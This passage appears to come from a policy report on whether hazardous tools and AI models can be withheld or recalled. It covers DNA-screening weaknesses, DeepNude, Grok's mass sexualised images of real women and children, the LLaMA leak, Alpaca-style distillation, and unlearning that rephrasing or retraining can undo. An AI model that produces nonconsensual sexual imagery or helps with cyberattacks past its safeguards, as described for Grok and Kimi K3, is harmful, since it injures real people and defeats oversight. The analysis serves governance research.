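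Before publishing in Science in October 2025, the team worked with DNA companies and the makers of screening software on a repair, which neither of the earlier groups had been in a position to do. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial the updated systems caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. Companies were already using the new software by the time the public learned of the weakness. In its 2012 report on H5N1, the advisory board had similarly said that it might be right to delay publishing a finding until countermeasures were ready. With bird flu that could have meant waiting years for better vaccines, whereas a software company can send out an update in an afternoon once it has written one.

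The researchers published the finding and the overall results openly, but placed the hazardous data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who is asking for access and why. It grants access in tiers according to how dangerous the material is, and approved users sign an agreement on what they may do with it. This is close to the system that the US government had failed to find in the spring of 2012.

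The job was easier in 2025, though, because the people who most needed the screening data were a fairly small number of companies and specialists who could be identified in advance. The H5N1 details interested laboratories and health ministries around the world, some in countries on poor terms with Washington, so any list of approved readers would have been long and politically awkward.

### What tiered access can keep back

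Tiered access works best on specific, bulky material that takes effort to produce. Someone who wanted to defeat a screening system could use a file showing which variants had passed it, while ordinary readers lose nothing by not having that file. Tiered access also spares defenders the kind of delay that withholding the botulinum sequence caused, because a qualified sceptic can apply for the screening data and check the work.

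How long the protection lasts depends partly on the repair. The old list of successful variants is much less useful against a company that has installed the new software, but it is as dangerous as ever against one that has not. Some companies may not screen at all. The United States had rules meant to steer federally funded researchers towards suppliers that screen, but the May 2025 order required officials to revise or replace both those rules and the pathogen policy.

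The finding itself cannot be withheld, because the paper had to disclose that a weakness existed to persuade anyone to fix it. The same difficulty arose with the encryption findings of 2026. A reader with the right training knows what to try, and the design software the team used is open to anyone. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2026 paper on a related proposal for chemistry, groups possible attackers by their resources. They range from lay people with only consumer equipment and no training in chemistry or machine learning, through small, committed groups, to states, which may be able to rebuild the withheld data and models. Tiered access probably hinders the small groups most, because they might be able to use a finished dataset but would struggle to produce one.

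The keeper of the data also cannot take it back after sharing it. A signed agreement gives honest scientists a reason to be careful and makes it possible to punish dishonest ones, but their copies are as permanent as any other leaked file. Each approval adds someone who could lose the material or have it stolen. A strict keeper reduces that risk but also turns away people who could have improved the defences.

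Withholding a dataset also becomes less useful as prediction improves. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on governance, notes that AI models can increasingly predict results that once required experiments on animals, including some about which hosts a virus can infect. In 2012 the only way to get Fouchier's data without his paper was to repeat the laboratory work. If a model can eventually approximate those data well, withholding the original measurements will protect much less, and controls will have to rely more on the models themselves and on the companies that turn designs into DNA. A specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that present screening systems look for known proteins of concern, and that recognising dangerous proteins that nobody has yet seen will be harder.

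## DeepNude: an app withdrawn within days

DeepNude turned a photo of a clothed woman into a realistic nude on an ordinary home computer. Its maker withdrew it in June 2019, four days after releasing it. DNA screening can work because a dangerous design has to pass through a supplier and a laboratory before it harms anyone, but a program that fakes photographs needs neither.

The maker, an anonymous programmer who called himself Alberto, put Windows and Linux versions on a website on 23 June. Cole (2019) tested the app for the technology site Motherboard in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*. The free version covered each image with a large watermark, while the $50 version left only a "FAKE" stamp in the corner, which anyone could crop out. Alberto had built the app on pix2pix, open-source software that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed in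 2017, and he said he had trained it on more than 10,000 nude photos of women. The app worked only on women. He told Cole that he had money problems, that Photoshop could already do the same job, and that if he didn't do it, "someone else will do it in a year".

Cole's article appeared on 26 June. Visitors overwhelmed the servers within a day, and on 27 June Alberto announced that he was taking the app down. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quotes the developers' reason: "The probability that people will misuse it is too high." The developers counted 545,162 visits to the site and 95,464 active users in June. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) thought most of this activity probably came in the day after the article. If so, the coverage that led to the app's withdrawal also brought it most of its users. This is an attention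 hazard, though without the coverage the app would have stayed on sale.

### What was already out

The developers also shut down the cloud server that supplied the trained model to newly installed copies. But within a week people were sharing cracked copies of the paid version with the model included, according to The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019). Some people had fixed bugs and removed the "fake" stamp, and others had added malware. One chat server offering the software had more than 20,000 members. Programmers also recovered readable code from the finished app and posted it on the code-hosting site GitHub, or wrote their own versions after studying how the app worked.

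The quick rebuilds show that many programmers had the skill to make such an app. They don't confirm Alberto's prediction that someone else would have made one within a year, because these programmers, like the students who rebuilt GPT-2, were following a demonstration.

GitHub disabled several copies in July after people reported them. It told Motherboard that it did not proactively monitor uploads, and after the Deeptrace study came out in September, Quartz reported that versions were apparently still online. Moderation is difficult partly because most code has legitimate uses. *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024) explains that GitHub relies on human reviewers for most violations, and that in copyright cases it does not disable copies of a project until it has confirmed that they contain the same material. If GitHub treated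 DeepNude the same way, it had to check each copy separately. The company did not propose an explicit rule against projects designed to make intimate images of people without their consent until 2024, in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*.

The launch had also shown that such a product had buyers. Two new websites soon offered what they called an improved DeepNude, at prices from $1 a photo to $20 for a month's unlimited use. An owner can also reverse a withdrawal, and DeepNude's creators did so after about three weeks. They had said that they did not want to make money this way, but on 19 July they put the software up for sale. According to Ajder and colleagues, an anonymous buyer paid $30,000 for it.

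### How closely later services descend from the app

On 11 July 2019, two weeks after the takedown, someone launched a Telegram bot that did the same thing. Users sent it a photo and got back a faked nude. The bot ran on the operator's servers, so it worked on a phone. It was free unless users paid to remove watermarks and skip the queue. This made it an easier option for anyone put off by DeepNude's price or by installing software.

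Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, investigated the bot a year later. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) estimates that users had publicly shared faked images of about 104,852 women by the end of July 2020. The figure counts photos in the two most active channels, so some women may appear more than once, and it leaves out images that users kept or sent privately. The Classification Office, New Zealand's media regulator, cites a figure of more than 680,000 women for all the images the bot created. In a poll of the bot's users, 70 per cent said they were mainly interested in private individuals, and 16 per cent chose celebrities.

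Sensity's researchers said the bot "likely" ran an open-source version of DeepNude. If so, the code presumably came from the free copies, because the bot appeared eight days before the sale.

The evidence linking other successors to DeepNude varies. The cracked copies were the original program. The two websites claimed a connection, but they had a commercial reason to use a famous name. Volkert and Ajder (2020), in *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, found several paid services that had cloned "a popular app" for undressing women. They did not name the app, although DeepNude is the obvious candidate. Any link to the larger services that came later would be guesswork. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) connected four of them, including Clothoff, to each other, and reported tens of millions of visits in four months.

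Indicator (2025), a publication that tracks online deception, dates the spread of these services among schoolchildren to 2023, when general-purpose AI models made it possible to target anyone from a single photo. If that is right, today's services would probably exist even if DeepNude had never been released. Its code mattered most in the first year or two, when it gave people without technical skill a capability they might otherwise have had to wait for. The withdrawal delayed their access only briefly, by a few days for anyone willing to download a cracked copy and by two weeks for anyone who found the bot.

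### Fifty thousand models of real people

Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, made a much larger withdrawal in May 2025, when it banned all models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, it cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Many of the models on the site are small add-on files that let a general image model reproduce one person's appearance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that the site's deepfake models overwhelmingly targeted women, some famous and others much less well known.

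Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. A reporter used a list of them kept by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, to look for copies on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that he found more than 5,000. Civitai had promised uploaders "a short period of time" before the deletions, and users spent it organising a joint effort to save the files. Advance notice is fair to people with legitimate work on a site, but it also helps anyone who wants to defeat the ban.

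The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. That is a minimum, since volunteers were still uploading files and nobody can count the copies on private computers. Even so, most of the deleted models did not turn up in that search, which suggests that the ban made many of them harder to get. The copies also had generic names such as "Test model", which hid them from Hugging Face's moderators but also from people casually searching for a celebrity.

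Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied a broader group of image models, whose makers advertise them for uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. They found 8,318 such models on one archive site. Of these, 997 (12 per cent) were no longer on Civitai but remained available through the archive. Civitai had already tightened its content rules once, on 23 April 2025, and models were moved to the archive en masse the next day. Civitai itself received almost as many new uploads of these models in May (446) as in April (451).

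The same study found that the archive relied heavily on files stored at Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 files that the researchers traced. Hosting sites could therefore remove a lot of material by acting against a fairly small group. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share digital fingerprints of the files they ban, so that other sites can recognise copies. This would not affect files that people keep at home, where copies of leaked language models also survive.

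### Grok: a service its owner could change

The third withdrawal involved a closed system, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into its social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok in public posts to undress women and children in real photos or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, with help from AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), so its estimate for children rests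 on about a hundred images. The three million is not a count of victims because, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the group did not assess whether the people shown had consented.

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted. On 14 January the company said it had blocked all users on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing.

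The restrictions had a measurable effect where they applied. The research group AI Forensics had found that around half of 20,000 Grok images sampled from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. In *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), it reported that the share was below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Earlier changes probably caused most of this fall, since the second restriction was only announced on the 14th. The group also found that Grok's own website and app would still produce far more explicit images than the version on X.

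Because Grok is a closed model, xAI could still restrict its use after release, which DeepNude's maker could no longer do once people had downloaded the app. But the campaign group's estimate works out at roughly 270,000 sexualised images a day, so even a short delay added many images that later restrictions could not remove.

### The image and the service

A faked image harms the woman it depicts for as long as someone has it. Poynter (2019) described a 27-year-old in Singapore, called Rose in the report, who found a months-old photo of herself in a sex forum, altered so that she appeared naked. Shutting down an app does nothing for someone in her position. She has to get the picture removed from each place it appears, and people who have saved it can post it again. But withdrawing an app can protect women who have not yet become victims, if its users have no convenient substitute.

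Civitai's models of real people combine the two harms. Each model is a tool aimed at a particular person, and anyone who has the file can keep making new images of her.

### What takedowns achieve

The closest study of a takedown in this field concerns a site for sharing images, not a tool for making them. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, closed on 5 May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent and required platforms to remove them on request. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites. They used activity in each site's other pornographic sections to predict how busy its deepfake section would have been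 without these events, then compared that with actual activity.

Activity went up. One forum averaged 737 more deepfake posts a week than predicted, and 111 more newly active contributors. A request board on 4chan, an anonymous message site, had about 3,300 more posts a week, and 86 per cent of the threads the researchers sampled there asked for fake sexual images of someone. On the third site, posts labelled as AI-generated rose by about 100 a week, while two related categories did not change significantly. The researchers found no evidence that any of the three sites was taking images down.

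The study cannot separate the effect of the new law from that of the closure, and on the first forum the rise began in March, before either. Migration also doesn't easily explain the size of the increase. MrDeepfakes had fewer than 49,000 posts in about seven years, an average of about 130 a week, and the extra posts on the first forum alone were more than five times that rate. Demand was probably growing for other reasons, such as better tools. The findings are good evidence that closing a major site did not reduce activity elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the growth.

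Takedowns seem to work mainly by making a tool harder to get. After June 2019 a DeepNude user had to find a cracked copy and risk installing malware, which must have discouraged some of the curious. The Telegram bot removed that obstacle for anyone who heard of it. A takedown therefore protects people only until someone offers an equally easy substitute. Because a substitute needs advertising, payments and web hosting, pressure on the companies that supply them can do more than a complaint about a single app. Payment companies, for example, helped bring about the deletion of 50,000 models at Civitai. In 2025 much of that pressure was still missing. Indicator found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for undressing tools since 10 September, and that six of the ten leading sites let visitors log in with a Google account. Those ten sites had more than 10 million visits in October,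 4 per cent more than six months earlier.

The European Union has since made the services themselves illegal. Lawmakers agreed on the ban in May 2026 after the outrage over Grok, Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported, and it began to apply on 2 December. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell AI systems meant for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, or systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. The first rule fits a product like DeepNude, while the second could reach a general chatbot like Grok, even if its owner says it was built for something else. The second rule also requires the safeguards before launch, when there are no images to recall.

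## The LLaMA leak: model weights that could not be recalled

In February 2023 Meta tried to control its language model LLaMA by letting only approved researchers download the weights. About a week later anyone could get them, and Meta could no longer take them back.

### From approved researchers to a public torrent

The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta's legal and policy teams objected when researchers in Paris asked to publish the model, then called Genesis. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that an open approach could attract regulators. But OpenAI's ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and Zuckerberg wanted to release something quickly.

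*Runaway LLaMA* reports that Meta compromised by letting researchers at universities, government agencies and non-profits apply for the weights from 24 February if they accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* adds that Meta promised to decide each application case by case. Meta gave the model to about 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Meta controlled who received the files, but each recipient then held a complete working copy, so one careless or disloyal person could defeat the arrangement.

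On 3 March someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the message site 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta did not deny the leak, and a spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

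Meta meanwhile asked websites to remove copies of the weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which accused the project llama-dl of hosting the files or helping people download them. The contractor also alleged that most copies of the project infringed Meta's copyright in the same way. Because there were more than a hundred copies, GitHub accepted this and applied the notice to all 403 projects.

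As copyright enforcement this was quick and broad, but it came 17 days after the torrent and didn't affect people who had already saved the files or were sharing them directly. It might not have lasted on GitHub either, because the site restores contested material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. To prevent that, Meta would have had to sue and argue that copyright covers a model's weights, which was unsettled.

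### From data centre to phone in eleven days

By the time Meta sent that notice, volunteers had made the model much easier to use. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) recorded their progress almost day by day. A free program called llama.cpp could run LLaMA on ordinary computers. It could use weights stored less precisely, which shrank the smallest model from about 13.5 gigabytes to 4. Somebody got LLaMA working, extremely slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card.

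On 12 March another developer released a simple installer. The next day, Willison noted, LLaMA was running on a phone at 26 seconds per token. By 14 March, eleven days after the torrent appeared, it was producing one token per second on an older phone.

Approved researchers could have written some of this software without a leak, but thousands of hobbyists could try it, report faults and improve it only because they had the weights. Fortune (2024) reported that LLaMA caught on with developers because it was free, unlike OpenAI's models. The leak therefore gave Meta a large following it had not planned for, and so a commercial reason to stop resisting.

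### The senators' letter and the harm that followed

On 6 June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread. They asked what risks it had assessed beforehand, how it had vetted the researchers, and what it had done since to track misuse. They also noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note impersonating someone's son and asking for money to get out of a difficult situation, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field, but pointed out that only the owner of a central service can update it after abuse.

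VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told staff that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". About a week later, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a version for commercial use. Meta released Llama 2 to businesses as well as researchers that July. At a Senate hearing the same month, Blumenthal acknowledged that the new version came with more documentation of safety work but said he suspected that business decisions were driving the release, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press.

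After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The misuse the senators could cite three months later was milder. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had shown that LLaMA would readily produce racist text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the July hearing that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited". He had little reason to understate the danger, since he was worried about future open models and his company sold closed ones.

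One explanation for the limited harm is that LLaMA offered criminals little they didn't already have. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter and whose company was reproducing LLaMA's training data, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper methods. He had a stake in open models, but the argument is plausible for 2023. The evidence is thin, though, because a fraudulent message written on someone's own computer doesn't show which model wrote it, and Meta had no way to see what people did with their copies.

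Supporters of open release also argued that the leak had changed little. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, thought releasing LLaMA had made little difference to how far such models spread, because a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published a better one, Falcon. But Falcon, like the students' copy of GPT-2, came after the original, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened if LLaMA had not been released. Manning's stronger argument was that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and that it is often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it.

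The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that Zuckerberg also defended open release by pointing to how limited AI systems still were, and that he accepted Meta would have to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence. In a podcast that Analytics India Magazine quoted, he said that the balance of interests at the time strongly favoured "doing this more openly".

Open-weight models are now far more capable, and the best ones come from China. In summer 2026, British and US government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, but the UK's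 AI Security Institute concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself if told to and given initial access. The institute called the growing cyber ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The benefits have grown too. At about the same time, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off a break-in by OpenAI's agents. A defender in that position needs a model that will handle hostile code without refusing and that no supplier can switch off, and an attacker wants the same things. Meta's enthusiasm had cooled by then. In 2025 its executives discussed "de-investing" in Llama and using competitors' closed models, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*. A spokesperson said the company remained fully committed to developing Llama.

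### Alpaca: fifty-two thousand borrowed answers

LLaMA was awkward to use at first. It continued whatever text it received, so a user who wanted a poem about pandas had to type the beginning of a page that would contain one. OpenAI had used a lot of human labour to teach its models to follow instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) presented a much cheaper way to do this.

The Stanford University team started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, and had it generate more tasks of the same kind and answer them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. The team then trained the smallest LLaMA model on the examples, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

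In a blind test, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The result surprised them, but they admitted that the test was limited. It mostly covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, so the near-tie is weak evidence of how the two models compare on harder work. Alpaca also made things up, such as naming the wrong city as the capital of Tanzania. The $600 price is slightly misleading as well, because it only covered teaching the model to respond like a helpful assistant. Most of Alpaca's ability came from LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train.

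Stanford put a demonstration of Alpaca online on 13 March 2023 and closed it on 21 March. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the reasons as "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". The code and the examples stayed on GitHub, as Gizmodo noted. The examples took up 21.7 megabytes, small enough to attach to an email. By the time the demonstration closed, others no longer needed it. Willison (2023), in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine*, reported on 16 March that the company Replicate had trained its own copy and published step-by-step instructions.

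Taori and colleagues had expected something like this. They wrote that releasing the recipe revealed that such a model was feasible, which would help people with bad intentions, but they hoped it would also prompt researchers to work on defences. They had added a content filter and a hidden watermark to the demonstration, and acknowledged that anyone who trained their own version could avoid both. Closing the demonstration therefore stopped Stanford from serving harmful answers and probably deterred people who would not set up their own model, but it did not affect anyone willing to follow the recipe.

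OpenAI had even less control. Its terms prohibited customers from using its services to develop competing models, and the Stanford team gave this as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research. But someone who downloads the examples from GitHub may never have agreed to those terms. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but anyone can still train a model on the 52,000 answers Stanford generated with it.

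### The allegations of 2026

Alpaca's makers explained openly what they had done. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, roughly 300 times the number of examples used to train Alpaca. Anthropic could count the exchanges because they passed through its servers, but it could not directly observe how the companies used the answers or how much their models improved as a result.

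A second accusation came in the summer, when Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's report gave no number of accounts or outputs and included no reply from Moonshot, but the publication considered the charge more credible because of the government test results. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but averaged only 32.2 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests of that kind, so a company that learned from Claude's answers would have collected many examples of ordinary programming but very few of hacking.

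This fits the accusation but falls well short of proving it. Chinese models have trailed American ones in cyber ability since at least early 2025, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored even lower on the same test. Moonshot might have been weaker in this area or focused on others. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the two models' behavior in detail, or from records of the accounts and what happened to the data.

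If The Decoder's explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model limit what rivals can copy as well as what users can do, because rivals cannot train on answers the model never gave. A developer that adds such a safeguard months after launch gets much less of this benefit, since competitors may already have saved the earlier answers. Closing accounts is less effective for the same reason.

### Two models that Microsoft took down

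Meta had never meant to release LLaMA to everyone, but Microsoft twice published models for anyone to download and then withdrew them. On 15 April 2024 one of its research teams released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and removed it within about a day. The team apologised on X and said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a check for abusive and harmful output that the company required before release. By then people had downloaded the weights, which they soon reposted on Hugging Face.

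VibeVoice stayed up longer. It turns a script into a long spoken conversation and can imitate a voice from a short recording. Microsoft published it in late August 2025 and disabled the project's code page on 5 September, after finding that people had used it in ways that did not match its stated purpose. Users kept copies of the code and weights online, including the largest version.

People copied WizardLM-2 within a day, so taking VibeVoice down nine days earlier would probably not have stopped it from circulating, though it might have limited the number of copies and the misuse in the meantime. Microsoft was also in a weaker legal position than Meta because it had released both models under permissive licences that allowed people to copy and share them. It could not plausibly accuse those who reposted the files of infringement.

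Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had skipped a test. That did not make the model harmful, and running the test late might have found nothing wrong. There was more evidence of danger with VibeVoice, because Microsoft had seen people misuse it. Removing the official version of VibeVoice ended the company's part in distributing it and, as with DeepNude, made the tool less convenient for newcomers.

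### Making a model forget before release

Since a developer cannot recall published weights, it might try to remove the dangerous knowledge before release, which researchers call machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for methods that meet a strict standard, where the altered model is practically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. They argue that much of the work called unlearning only suppresses outputs. Some methods train the model to refuse, and others make it give confused answers on certain subjects. Rephrasing the question or asking it in another language often brings the knowledge back.

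One of their examples applies directly to distillation. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on worked math solutions that another model wrote, and a court later orders the company to make its model forget them. The company could pass a simple test of forgetting by teaching the model to fail on those problems. But the model might still solve many other problems with the reasoning it learned from the solutions, so deleting them doesn't necessarily remove the ability they taught.

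*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) measured how easily forgotten material returns. The researchers applied several unlearning methods to two open-weight models and then retrained the models briefly. In one test, the model had to forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method cut its accuracy on that material from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the settings. A single round of retraining on the same material raised it back to about 77 per cent.

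That was the hardest test for the method, because the researchers retrained the model on exactly what it was supposed to have unlearned. Someone who already has a dangerous document gains less from a model that can reproduce it. But Xu and colleagues found that related and even unrelated text also restored the lost knowledge, but more slowly. They conclude that unlearning had mostly hidden the information inside the model. Their models were small and the material was harmless, so the exact figures may not apply to a large model that contains information about weapons.

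The researchers could make forgetting permanent by applying the unlearning methods more aggressively, but this usually ruined the rest of the model too. In one case, the loss seemed both permanent and confined to the intended material. This suggests that reliable unlearning may be possible, though an attacker who keeps trying new ways to retrain the model might still find one that works. The attacker doesn't need much money either, since training Alpaca, a model of about the same size as these, cost less than $100.

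A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by leaving the dangerous material out of the training data. This meets the strict definition, since the model never saw the material. But the developer must decide what is dangerous before paying for training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and must find every document that contains it. Even then, someone who has the missing material can train the published model on it.

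## OpenAI's o1: a result shown with its method hidden

Meta lost control of LLaMA because outsiders had the weights. OpenAI has usually kept the weights of its best models to itself, and competitors have built equivalents anyway. OpenAI's releases are therefore a better guide to what people can do when they know little more than that something is possible.

In an early case, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. By August the largest public version had 774 million parameters. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown University students, published their own version of the full model, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI did not release the original until November. *OpenGPT-2*, the students' paper with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Neither student had worked on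 language models before.

The students had much more than proof that the model could be built, though. OpenAI had published a paper on the design and released the smaller models and the tool that prepared text for them. The students also reused code and settings from Grover, a similar model by other researchers. They tried several times to ask OpenAI how it had cleaned its data, without success, and had to guess. OpenAI disclosed far less about o1.

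### What OpenAI showed in September 2024

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model to write out its reasoning at length, in a "chain of thought", before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. In simulated programming contests, o1 did better than 89 per cent of human competitors, compared with 11 per cent for GPT-4o.

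OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It said competitive advantage was one of the factors it had weighed, along with user experience and the chance to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation.

Outsiders could still infer a lot about the method. OpenAI named the general technique, reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. It called the process highly data-efficient, which suggested that training did not need a huge number of worked examples. It also published the full reasoning for a few sample problems, and said the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said publicly that nobody had programmed these habits in. Anyone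 using o1 could also read the summaries and time the answers.

Two charts were probably the most useful part for a rival deciding whether to invest. They showed o1's AIME score rising steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for training, and again as it let the model think for longer. The scale was logarithmic, so each further gain took several times as much computing power as the last, but a laboratory with enough money could see that spending it would bring some improvement.

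The idea was also familiar. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the new models as an extension of the trick of telling a model to "think step by step", which people had used for about two years.

OpenAI did not reveal in its announcement how it scored the model's attempts, or whether o1 searched systematically through alternative lines of reasoning. Public hints about the method may have misled people. In its introduction to the interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital compared the approach to AlphaGo, which had mastered the board game Go partly by searching through possible moves. Lightman had also co-written a well-known 2023 paper on scoring each step of a model's reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek later tried both search and step-by-step scoring, but neither worked well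 enough to keep.

### How DeepSeek matched it

Before the end of 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model that solved 50 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 45 per cent for the early version of o1. DeepSeek released a stronger model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek's researchers explained their method in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and in a version that Nature published that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

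The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large general model the company had already trained. They gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks, and had it try each one 16 times. A correct answer earned a point and a wrong one earned nothing. The model also received a separate reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The researchers didn't score the reasoning itself.

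The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score from the attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the correct attempts. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the problem provides no training signal about correctness, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

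With this training alone, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its steps. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, the researchers therefore started again from the base model and added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training.

An expanded version of the preprint puts the cost at $294,000, assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour. Like the $600 for Alpaca, this figure excludes the base model, which was the expensive part. It also excludes the earlier experiments. But for a company that already had a strong base model, adding o1's kind of reasoning was cheap.

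The table compares R1 with the full version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024, and with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as R1 but without the long reasoning. The scores come from the *DeepSeek-R1* paper.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), per cent | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
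| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), per cent | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), per cent | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions), per cent | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

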